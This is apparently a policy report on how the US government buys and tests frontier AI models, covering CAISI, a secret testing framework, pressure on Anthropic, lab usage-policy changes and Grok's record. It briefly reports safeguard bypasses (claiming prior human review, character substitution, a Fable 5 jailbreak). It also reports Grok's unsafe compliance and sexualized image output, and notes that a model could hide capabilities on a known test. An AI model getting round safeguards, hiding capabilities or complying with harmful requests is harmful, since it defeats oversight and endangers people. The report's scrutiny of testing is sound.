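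CAISI can't block a release or a sale, but its findings can still help developers fix weaknesses in their models. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that, in CAISI's work with Anthropic, testers got around a model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses. A lab has much more reason to repair a flaw like that than to accept a finding that its model is unsuitable for a large customer.

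CAISI is also short of money. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and supports calls for at least $100 million a year. Even $100 million would be only about 3.5% of the $2.9 billion or so that agencies have been committing to AI contracts each year, by Denford and colleagues' count. The current budget is about 0.5% of that total.

More money wouldn't solve the problem of finding staff without ties to the labs. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up Anthropic equity and moved across the country to become CAISI's director. The administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the government. A tester's former employer is a reasonable concern, but many of the people who know how to test these models have worked for a lab, and Burns had already given up his shares.

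In June 2026 administration officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican U.S. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House that month asking that CAISI publish its research where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe products.

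### The unpublished framework of June 2026

The pause came while the administration was setting up a different review. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order directing officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. The order also required officials to design a voluntary framework with the labs. Fortune (2026) reports that the government can review a model for up to 30 days before its launch.

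The administration announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but didn't publish it. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official who confirmed this gave no immediate details about the metrics or how the government would report results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft in July and suggested edits. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

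There are good reasons to keep parts of a hacking test secret. A lab that knew the questions could train its model to do well, or to hide what it can do, and a hostile government could learn which weaknesses worry American officials. These reasons don't explain why the rules are secret too, since a lab could know what standard its model must meet without seeing the questions.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organizations, among them the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, made a similar argument in a September letter. They accepted that the government might withhold some portions of the framework but wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that sharing the rules only with the largest labs could help those labs shape the review and keep out smaller competitors.

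### The government as buyer, promoter and tester

A buyer usually has good reason to want an honest test, because it will suffer if the product fails. An army that tests rifles before issuing them doesn't have a conflict of interest just because it is also the customer. A conflict arises when the officials responsible for the test would gain from a good result.

The Trump administration has told agencies to adopt AI quickly. Hegseth wrote in his January strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who delays a system because of a worrying test is working against the department's stated priority. Civilian agencies have a similar problem because, under M-25-21, the Chief AI Officer must "champion" the agency's AI goals and also decides whether to waive the safeguards.

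CAISI doesn't buy models for other agencies, but Commerce has made it the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, concludes that CAISI's tests may be rigorous but aren't independent of industry influence. CAISI's publications give some grounds for concern, since the two reports that Budd praised both found fault with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Such reports suit the government, while a critical report on Gemini could embarrass the Pentagon. But CAISI's predecessor published test results for an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024, so a government tester can report openly on American companies.

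The NSA is in the most awkward position. Its parent, the Pentagon, is in court with Anthropic, while the NSA itself has reportedly used Mythos, and the NSA's director now decides whether Anthropic's models are covered. Under the May proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, reviewers from a government body would have to step aside if that body was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the company. On a natural reading, that rule would bar NSA reviewers from judging Anthropic's models today. The review would be fairer but would lose some of the government's best hackers.

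Congress has dealt with a similar conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up and gave regulation to a separate commission.

Britain hasn't made that separation for AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which signed partnerships with both companies in 2025. The department also wants AI to improve public services and attract investment. A harsh report from the institute could embarrass ministers who had just announced a partnership. But the institute doesn't decide who wins contracts. Like CAISI, it relies on labs for access to unreleased models and can't block a release.

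No public evidence shows that either government softened a test result to protect a purchase. Since so many results are secret, outsiders probably wouldn't know if this had happened.

### Political use of a failed test

A government could also be too harsh on a lab it disliked. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The government lifted the last restrictions on June 30, after private negotiations.

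Sexton writes that the order didn't follow a systematic evaluation. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and alerted officials who hadn't taken part in the earlier safety tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, but the government didn't restrict it. Sexton asks whether the administration was inclined to punish Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, suggests that the episode might preview how the administration will regulate AI.

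Political hostility is one possible explanation, and security is another. Five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) accepted in an August letter that the government may have had real security concerns. They also noted that Anthropic wasn't the only lab affected, since OpenAI had limited access to its newer GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. They complained that outsiders couldn't tell how officials had decided, and asked for the standards, the legal authority, and a way for companies to submit technical evidence and appeal.

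Sexton proposes replacing improvised decisions with a process set out in law. This would help because officials would have to explain why one model failed and a similar one passed. But it would also give them a formal power to keep a model off the market, and Sexton concedes that future administrations could misuse it. Private auditors might offer some protection, but under the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary would still issue the order. A lab couldn't count on the courts either, given how far the D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon in September.

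Tying the test to government contracts would limit the damage from an unfair result. A lab that wrongly failed would lose those sales but could keep its other customers while it appealed.

### Tests that miss real use

Even an honest tester can miss faults that appear only in use. CAISI may test a model months before an agency connects it to agency records. A new version, a special government edition or a new set of instructions can change how a model behaves.

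Small tests can also miss rare errors. Suppose an agency gives a model 300 sample benefit claims and it makes no mistakes. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no mistakes would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. The agency could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 1%, but not that it was much lower. In an office that handles 100,000 claims a year, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 1,000 wrong decisions. The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles the real claims, which may not be true if the difficult cases are unusual.

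This is an argument for more testing, of a different kind. One national review could check whether a model gives dangerous help to attackers. Each agency would then test the model for the agency's own purpose, using hidden data, and repeat the test after every significant update. M-25-22 already provides for much of this at civilian agencies.

### What an independent test would need

If a test decided who may sell, the tester would need to set the passing standard before seeing the results. Officials who choose the passing score afterward can pass a favored lab or fail an unpopular one. The standard can change as models improve, but it should be the same for every lab in the same round.

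The tester also shouldn't depend on money from either side. Under the FRONTIER Act, labs would pay the private auditors, and Sexton worries that a poor design could turn them into "rubber stamps". Hatheway notes that even METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models and publishes its findings, gets computing credits from labs it works with. A tester hired by an agency depends on the buyer instead, which is a problem if the agency has already decided to buy.

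A fee on all AI sales to the government could pay for a separate testing body. GSA already charges vendors on its main catalogue 0.75% of their sales. The same rate on $2.9 billion a year in AI sales would raise about $22 million, which is more than CAISI's current budget. But Congress should set the testing body's budget in advance, or that body would earn more whenever the government bought more AI.

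Published results should include the version tested, the method, the score and the intended use. Otherwise a lab could advertise a pass on a hacking test as proof that the model was safe for hospitals. Results from classified systems would have to stay partly secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested that the security review it proposed in May include classified reports to Congress and audits by the Government Accountability Office, which would at least show the results to people who hadn't bought the model.

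Finally, everyone should know beforehand what happens if a model fails a test. If the model showed a dangerous ability, the government might refuse to buy it until the lab had added protections and the model had passed a new test. If it performed poorly at one job, the government could bar it from that job and keep using it elsewhere. An agency might still need a waiver in an emergency, but the official who grants it shouldn't also be responsible for increasing the agency's use of AI.

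## How strong the pressure is and whether safety policies changed under it

People on every side of this dispute assume that government contracts put pressure on a lab, but they rarely say how much. The contracts bring in very little money for most labs, but a government that turns against a lab can hurt it far more by damaging the rest of its business.

### What the contracts are worth

The July 2025 awards could pay each lab at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic is the easiest lab to check because it had to publish its finances to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* (Particle News) reports that its annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from roughly $14 billion in February 2026 to $47 billion by about the end of May. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports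 third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year.

| Date | Anthropic's annualized revenue | $100 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $14 billion | 0.7% |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | 0.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $67 billion | 0.15% |

Anthropic's investor prospectus (S-1) fits these figures. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports that contracts with government agencies account for less than 1% of annual revenue. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that customers who were breaking Anthropic's policies or terms of service brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, apparently several times as much as government agencies did.

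The figure for agency contracts may leave out sales through contractors such as Palantir. In March, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars in expected 2026 revenue depended on Pentagon-related work, TechRound reported. If the amount were $500 million, it would be about 1% of revenue at the May rate but 3.6% at the February rate, the rate Amodei knew when he refused the Pentagon's terms.

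The award mattered even less to Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion in 2025. OpenAI reported annualized revenue of over $20 billion at the end of that year, and $100 million was at most 0.5% of that.

xAI is in a different position because of its parent company. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) reports that US agencies provided a fifth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of about $18.7 billion, or some $3.7 billion. In that year SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the military's main launch program. The total also includes xAI and the social network X, because SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) restated past accounts as if the companies had already merged. Without them, the government's share would probably be higher.

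The AI business is small by comparison. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) puts the combined first-quarter revenue of xAI and X at $818 million, so $100 million a year would be about 3% of revenue at that rate. But a dispute between xAI and the Pentagon over Grok would put SpaceX in conflict with a government that pays it about 37 times as much. SpaceX told investors that strong relationships with US agencies are critical to its business. The government also depends on SpaceX for most of its launches, though, so it couldn't easily stop using the company.

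A lab may value a contract for more than its payments, since a small prototype could lead to years of sales. But the whole government market is small next to the labs' commercial revenue. Agencies have been committing about $2.9 billion a year to AI contracts of every kind. If Anthropic had won all of them, its annual revenue at the May rate would have risen by about 6%.

### What a hostile government can take away

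When Hegseth announced in February that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, he threatened much more than its government sales. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) notes that Nvidia sells Anthropic chips it can't do without and also does business with the military. Taken literally, his statement would have made Nvidia choose between Anthropic and the military.

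Anthropic's sales depend on military contractors too. Fried reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which supply the Pentagon. If Anthropic had lost only 2% of that marketplace business because of the ban, it would have lost about $470 million a year at its May revenue rate, almost five times the most it could earn from the Pentagon award.

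In court, Anthropic's lawyer said Rao had estimated the harm to 2026 revenue at hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. The upper end assumed that many customers would read the ban broadly. When the lawyer asked for a promise that the government wouldn't retaliate further before the next hearing, James Harlow of the Justice Department said he was "not prepared to offer any commitments on that issue."

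A company seeking an emergency court order has a reason to give a high estimate of its losses, and Anthropic's total revenue more than tripled between February and May. But revenue might have grown faster without the dispute, and the boycott might have done more harm if Judge Lin hadn't blocked it within a month. Growth slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI.

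In March, Anthropic tried to reassure customers that the designation covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts. Standing up to the government also brought it some business. According to LightSource, Claude reached first place among free US apps on Apple's store on February 28, the day after the talks collapsed. But Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, which may be more nervous than people downloading an app.

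Anthropic also has large costs that it must pay even if sales fall. Its prospectus lists $637 billion in computing commitments, some of which require minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. It had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it could survive a bad year, but a long boycott would be dangerous.

### Export controls, clearances and political favor

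The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026 was a faster form of pressure. It led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for more than two weeks. At the May rate, Anthropic was earning about $129 million a day, so losing one day's sales would have cost it more than losing a year of the Pentagon award at its ceiling. The actual loss was smaller because customers could still use older models, but a future order could cover more of them.

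No public evidence shows that Commerce issued the order to punish Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms, but Hegseth connected the two. Two days after the order, he posted that the Pentagon had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever" and that each day proved the decision right, according to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). Roytburg also cites press reports that Amazon researchers found the flaw that led to the order and took it to the White House. Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells its models and competes with it.

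The order could also influence labs that did not receive one. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model, for fear of losing billions in the same way. OpenAI's later limits on GPT-5.6 fit that prediction, though security concerns could explain them too.

Security clearances give the government another hold over labs. A lab can't do classified work without a cleared facility and cleared staff, and Anthropic waited eighteen months for its facility clearance. Courts rarely interfere with clearance decisions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court gave the executive branch wide discretion over who gets a clearance. But losing a clearance matters little to a lab that has already decided to give up classified work.

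Political favor is harder to measure. Labs want faster permits for data centers, and most would like one federal AI law instead of many state laws. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its views on AI safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. The prospectus also mentions a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and possible antitrust scrutiny of the company's deals with cloud and chip companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports a further warning in the filing that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or to demand extra protections in their contracts.

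Companies list many unlikely dangers in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue them for leaving one out. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus therefore show which kinds of pressure its lawyers thought worth mentioning, but not how likely each kind is. Anthropic also told investors that it expects to continue its political advocacy, so at least on paper it accepts the risk of such pressure.

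### How the labs' rules changed

The labs have loosened their rules several times since 2024. The main case of a lab tightening its rules is Google's 2018 pledge, made in response to a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage.

| Date | Lab | Before | After | Company's reason | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google | No published ban on weapons work | No AI for weapons meant to injure people, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Responsible development of AI | Staff protest |
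| January 2024 | OpenAI | Ban on "weapons development" and on "military and warfare" uses | Ban on using the service to "develop or use weapons", but no general military ban | Simpler rules; some national security work fits its mission | Hope of government sales |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | General usage policy | Selected agencies may analyze foreign intelligence; bans on weapons design and domestic surveillance stay | Benefits such as fighting human trafficking | Hope of government sales; competition |
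| February 2025 | Google | The 2018 pledge | No list of forbidden applications; promises of human oversight and respect for international law | Democracies should lead in AI | Rivals' looser rules; a new administration; hope of sales |
| Late 2025 | Anthropic | Wider restrictions on government use | In talks, offers to keep only its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Support for national defense | The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses |
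| February 2026 | xAI | Short policy against harming people and developing weapons of mass destruction | "Any lawful use" term for classified work | No detailed public explanation | Hegseth's January order; SpaceX's other contracts; Musk's own views |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind | No promise to pause alone; regular risk reports and a public safety roadmap | A pause by one company wouldn't help if rivals continued | Political pressure; investors; commercial ambition |

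Most of the changes concern who may use a model and for what. The last one concerns whether a lab will build a dangerous model at all, so it affects everyone, not only the government's customers or targets.

### Google and OpenAI

Google's pledge had some effect while it lasted. In October 2018 the company withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles. Google also lacked some required certifications, so the pledge may not have been the only obstacle. It never promised to avoid all military work, and by the end of 2022 it had won a place on another Pentagon cloud contract.

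Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, five months before its July award, so the award can't have caused the change unless Google was already expecting it. Even then, $100 million a year would make little difference to Alphabet's finances. A broader wish for government business is a more plausible cause, since the pledge could have made Google's cloud division look unreliable to military customers. Competition is just as plausible. OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun to allow national security work by then, and Google's leaders cited a global contest over AI when they explained the change.

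OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in 2024, about eighteen months before the award. The company first told The Intercept that it wanted rules that were easy to remember and apply. That explains why it shortened the list of rules, but not why it removed the military ban. OpenAI then added that some national security uses fit its mission, mentioned cybersecurity work with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and said it wanted the new policy to allow discussion of such work. So OpenAI gave the prospect of government work as one reason for the change. It may also have believed that a ban covering both missile design and network defense was too broad.

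Meta's example shows that a lab can loosen its military rules without expecting a large sale. In November 2024, the company made an exception to its ban on military use so that US agencies and their contractors could use its Llama models. The models were free to download, so license fees can't explain the decision. Meta said it wanted American models to become the world standard ahead of Chinese ones, though it may also have wanted political goodwill.

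### Anthropic's two kinds of change

Anthropic's retreat on government use gives the clearest evidence of contract pressure. In 2024, its exceptions let selected agencies do foreign intelligence work but kept the bans on designing or using weapons and on domestic surveillance. By the end of its talks with the Pentagon, it was defending only bans on *fully autonomous* weapons and *mass* domestic surveillance. These narrower bans permit a lot that the earlier rules did not, such as a program that helps design an ordinary missile or one that watches a small number of Americans under a lawful order.

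Anthropic gave up the earlier rules after the Pentagon asked it to drop all its restrictions. Changes of conviction may have made the concession easier, because Amodei thinks democracies need AI for their defense. But the Pentagon asked for particular changes and got many of them, which is stronger evidence of its influence than timing alone. Anthropic then kept its last two limits under threats that put far more than the contract at risk, so the effect of the pressure was limited.

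Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy looks suspicious because the company announced it on February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. The first version, from 2023, said the company would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version instead separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts many of the strictest safeguards in the second group.

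Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company couldn't achieve the strongest security alone.

Rewriting the scaling policy did not give the Pentagon the freedom it wanted to use Claude, because the policy covers the development of dangerous models and the two disputed limits were in a contract. Anthropic would also have needed longer than the few days of open threats to write such a document. If the rewrite was meant to please Hegseth, it failed, and Amodei publicly refused his demand two days later.

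The government may also have influenced the rewrite by failing to regulate. In its explanation, Anthropic referred to a political climate that favored growth and competitiveness over regulation. A lab that expected Congress to restrict its rivals could promise to pause and hope they would soon have to do the same. The promise becomes harder to keep as that hope fades. Anthropic would have faced this pressure even without a Pentagon contract.

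Investors are another possible influence. Anthropic had raised huge sums and would file for a share offering a few months later. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. This legally allows them to give up some profit but doesn't specify how much. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, because the company wants to sound normal. Nolan finds its warnings of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" highly unusual for a prospectus. Both could be right, since a filing that is alarming by Wall Street's standards can still seem mild to people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

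### When the Pentagon asked everyone

The spread of "any lawful use" terms is easier to trace to the government. Within four months of Hegseth's January order, xAI, OpenAI and Google had all accepted versions of the term, even though they had different leaders and different earlier policies.

The demand worked partly because each lab knew that if it refused, another could replace it, and Anthropic's expulsion at the end of February confirmed this. xAI probably gave up the least, because its published rules had never contained a broad military ban. Musk may have accepted the term because he agreed with it. OpenAI accepted it despite having claimed the same red lines as Anthropic.

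These agreements changed what labs will do for one customer. They aren't evidence for the more serious charge that labs began to publish false test results or hide their models' dangerous abilities. No public document shows a lab changing a published safety result to win or keep a government contract.

### Pressure from staff

Employees also press AI developers to turn down military work, and in 2018 they succeeded at Google. About 4,000 people there signed a letter that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew its Maven contract and published its pledge within days.

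Later protests achieved less. In 2024 Google fired about fifty employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Around 200 people at Google DeepMind asked the company that year to end its military contracts, but it kept them. In April 2026 hundreds of Google employees urged its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work, but Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon. Its earlier exit from the drone-swarm contest suggests that internal objections can still stop a single project, even when they can't change general policy.

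Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware team, resigned in March 2026 over the company's Pentagon agreement. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization deserved more deliberation than they had received. OpenAI had already amended the agreement, but it didn't withdraw.

In theory, staff should have a lot of power, because good AI researchers are scarce and rivals want to hire them. Fried reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million. At that rate, $100 million a year is the revenue from about fifteen average employees. The comparison is rough, because revenue doesn't fall by $6.6 million whenever someone leaves, but losing even a small team of senior researchers could cost a lab more than the award was worth.

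Several things weaken that power. Some employees support military work. Others object to their lab's contract but may think its safety research is too important to leave, or may own shares that would lose value in a fight with the government. Protests also work best when people know what they are protesting. The Maven protesters could describe a particular program, but most employees now can't read the classified parts of their company's agreements.

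Staff pressure can lead a lab to hold firm on its limits as well as to withdraw. A lab that recruits people by promising to take safety seriously would lose credibility with them if it gave up its best-known limits. That may have helped Anthropic's leaders refuse the Pentagon in February, though by then they had also put their own reputations behind the limits.

### What could separate contract pressure from other causes

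Dates can rule out some explanations. A contract signed in July can't have caused a policy change the previous February, unless the lab knew or hoped that the contract was coming. Dates are much less useful for choosing among the remaining explanations. Between 2024 and 2026, almost any policy change came after some contract and before another, and over the same period the government began to buy more AI, competition intensified, and the political climate turned against regulation.

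A better clue is whether a change gave the customer something it wanted. Anthropic's concessions on government use and the "any lawful use" terms both did. The scaling policy rewrite didn't, at least not directly, and was closer to the company's complaint about competitors. OpenAI had also allowed for competition in its April 2025 safety framework, saying it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards.

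Researchers could also look at what a company does after a contract ends. Anthropic lost most of its Pentagon work in 2026. If that work had been the main reason Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the company would have had less reason to leave the promise out afterward. But according to Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, Anthropic still won't slow down alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together. This favors competition as the explanation, although Anthropic still had reasons to seek the government's goodwill.

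Comparing the labs by their dependence on government money is a weaker test. SpaceX relies on it most, and xAI accepted the Pentagon's term with the least public resistance. But four companies are too few to show a reliable pattern, and xAI differs from the others in its owner's politics and its general attitude to safeguards.

Internal records would settle more than any of these comparisons. Suppose a lab's draft policy banned a use in May, a Pentagon official objected in June, and the ban was missing in July. Contract pressure would be the likely cause if emails showed that the lab's safety staff still supported the ban, but the objection might have changed nothing if the staff had already found the ban useless. A rejected draft can be more informative than a signed contract. The disputed OpenAI document that mentions "minimal refusal rates" would be good evidence even if OpenAI never signed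 it, because someone could compare what the Pentagon asked for with what it got.

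## What happened when products sold to government were found deficient

A lab can keep its written policies unchanged and still continue selling a deficient product, so this section examines product failures separately. Grok has the fullest record of them. The National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly had concerns about it in 2024, it posted praise of Hitler in July 2025, and it produced millions of sexualized images around the start of 2026. By June 2026 the military was using it for targeting.

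### Grok's early warnings and the Pentagon award

The first known warning is also the hardest to check, because it comes from unnamed people describing a classified review. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that the NSA reviewed several models in November 2024. According to people familiar with the review, the NSA found security concerns with Grok that it didn't find with other models, including Claude, and this put some Pentagon offices off using Grok. Unnamed sources also said that the Pentagon's AI office had declined to use Grok under the Biden administration because its training data was hard to trace, its safeguards were weak, and xAI hadn't done enough red teaming (attacking its own product to find weaknesses).

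The review is classified, so outsiders can't tell how serious the concerns were or whether xAI later dealt with them. The review also came before Grok 4, the model GSA offered to agencies.

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in its replies on X, and xAI took it offline for a time, according to PolitiFact. Two months earlier, it had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. xAI apologized for the July posts and blamed a change to its code. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

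On July 14, within a week of the posts, xAI announced its Pentagon award and a new product line for government customers. Mathews (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* that the company had most recently been in the news because its chatbot praised Hitler. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) quotes Douglas Matty, then head of the Pentagon's AI office, as saying that AI was "transforming" the department's ability to support its troops.

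Officials had presumably settled most of the award before the posts appeared, so the timing doesn't show that anyone studied the posts and decided they didn't matter. But an award for prototypes could have waited a few weeks. Senator Warren's office (2025) later asked whether Musk had benefited improperly from his time in government.

### GSA holds back, then approves

GSA seems to have been more cautious. According to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*, GSA staff met xAI representatives on June 4, 2025. An xAI service agreement marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25" then appeared on the website of Carahsoft, which resells software to the government. By mid-August, Carahsoft had taken down its federal xAI listing, and GSA had launched USAi, a platform where federal employees can try different models, without including Grok.

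FedScoop also cited a Wired report, whose unnamed sources believed GSA had dropped a planned xAI deal because of the antisemitic posts. GSA didn't confirm this. A spokesperson said a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination". GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said his staff would evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together and take the results to a safety board. Musk and Trump had also quarreled that summer, which could have held up a deal for reasons unrelated to safety.

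About six weeks later, on September 25, GSA announced the 42-cent agreement. The announcement gave no test results and didn't mention the July posts. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) notes that some Democrats in Congress and dozens of left-leaning groups considered Grok too inaccurate and biased for federal use.

A July 2025 executive order tells agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and accurate. According to Branch (2025), in *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios conceded at a Senate hearing in September that Grok's antisemitic answers obviously did not meet that standard. J.B. Branch, who works for Public Citizen, the group that organized the letters against Grok, argues that this admission should have led to a pause. That doesn't follow if xAI had fixed the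 fault by September. GSA's test results might have shown whether it had, but GSA didn't publish them.

### The sexualized images

Around the turn of 2026, people on X used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women and girls into sexualized pictures. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made 3 million such images in a few days. Tens of thousands of them depicted children.

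Governments elsewhere reacted quickly. French authorities searched X's Paris offices, the European Union opened an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. In the United States, California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop creating and distributing the images, and Arizona's attorney general began an investigation.

xAI limited the image tools to paying customers and said it had added safeguards. Branch, in *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment*, quotes Musk as saying that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that it made images only when users asked for them. Branch replies that a system isn't under control if people can predictably get around its safeguards.

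US agencies kept using Grok. The indecent images it generated suggest that xAI hadn't tested a major feature properly before releasing it, which should worry a customer that can't inspect the model for itself. The images don't prove that Grok was bad at office work such as summarizing reports.

One such customer, the Energy Department, was trying out Grok to answer questions and draft documents at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons. Branch noticed that the department's inventory listed the testing and the impact assessment as "in-progress". Federal rules require agencies to finish both before using AI for high-impact decisions, but this pilot may not have counted as high-impact.

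### Objections inside the government

In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal quoted an internal GSA report on Grok. GSA's AI team had concluded that the model's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", and had sent the report to senior officials. Unsafe compliance means carrying out harmful requests that a model should refuse. An unguarded configuration is presumably the model without the filters that a company or agency can add, so the finding doesn't show how Grok would behave with good filters. But the fault is similar to the one Musk admitted in July 2025.

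People who had reviewed Grok for the government also told the newspaper that it was unusually vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's buying arm, replied that GSA evaluates every model rigorously and had "followed established procedures" with Grok. At the time, the USAi website displayed xAI's logo but offered no xAI model. Unnamed sources said safety concerns were the main reason for the model's absence.

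Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, left in the middle of that month. His team had sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety problems, questioning whether it met the government's ethical standards. Unnamed people said he left partly because safety had become an afterthought. Johnson didn't confirm this, but referred reporters to a farewell post that praised his team for coping with "impossible situations", which fits that account but could mean many other things. Asked about Grok, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department was "excited" to have xAI on board and looked forward to using it on GenAI.mil.

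### Grok on classified networks

About ten days after Johnson left, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that a defense official had confirmed the agreement. The Pentagon was in a hurry because it was threatening to expel Anthropic, which made the only model on its classified networks. xAI had accepted the "any lawful use" term that Anthropic refused. Gregory Allen, who used to work on the Pentagon's AI strategy, told The Wall Street Journal that he didn't consider Grok and Claude equals across all the military's needs.

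The need for a replacement only partly explains why the warnings had so little effect. Hegseth had announced in January, before the talks with Anthropic collapsed, that Grok would go onto both classified and unclassified networks.

Some officials also found Grok good at imitating an adversary in war games, perhaps because it refuses fewer requests than other models do. If so, a trait that would be a serious fault in a public chatbot is useful for this job.

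In March, Warren (2026) asked Hegseth what the Pentagon had done about the NSA's and GSA's concerns, and whether it had put Grok through the usual testing for military purchases. Her letter also mentioned that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had appeared in Google's search results the year before, which is a concern because the supplier will handle secrets.

The most detailed public account of what Grok does for the military came from a pollution lawsuit. The civil rights group NAACP had sued xAI over gas turbines that power its data centers, and in June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, filed a statement in support of the request. Stanley wrote that Grok had helped US forces deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets"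 in the first four days of combat in Iran. Grok was also running in the Maven Smart System for "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment".

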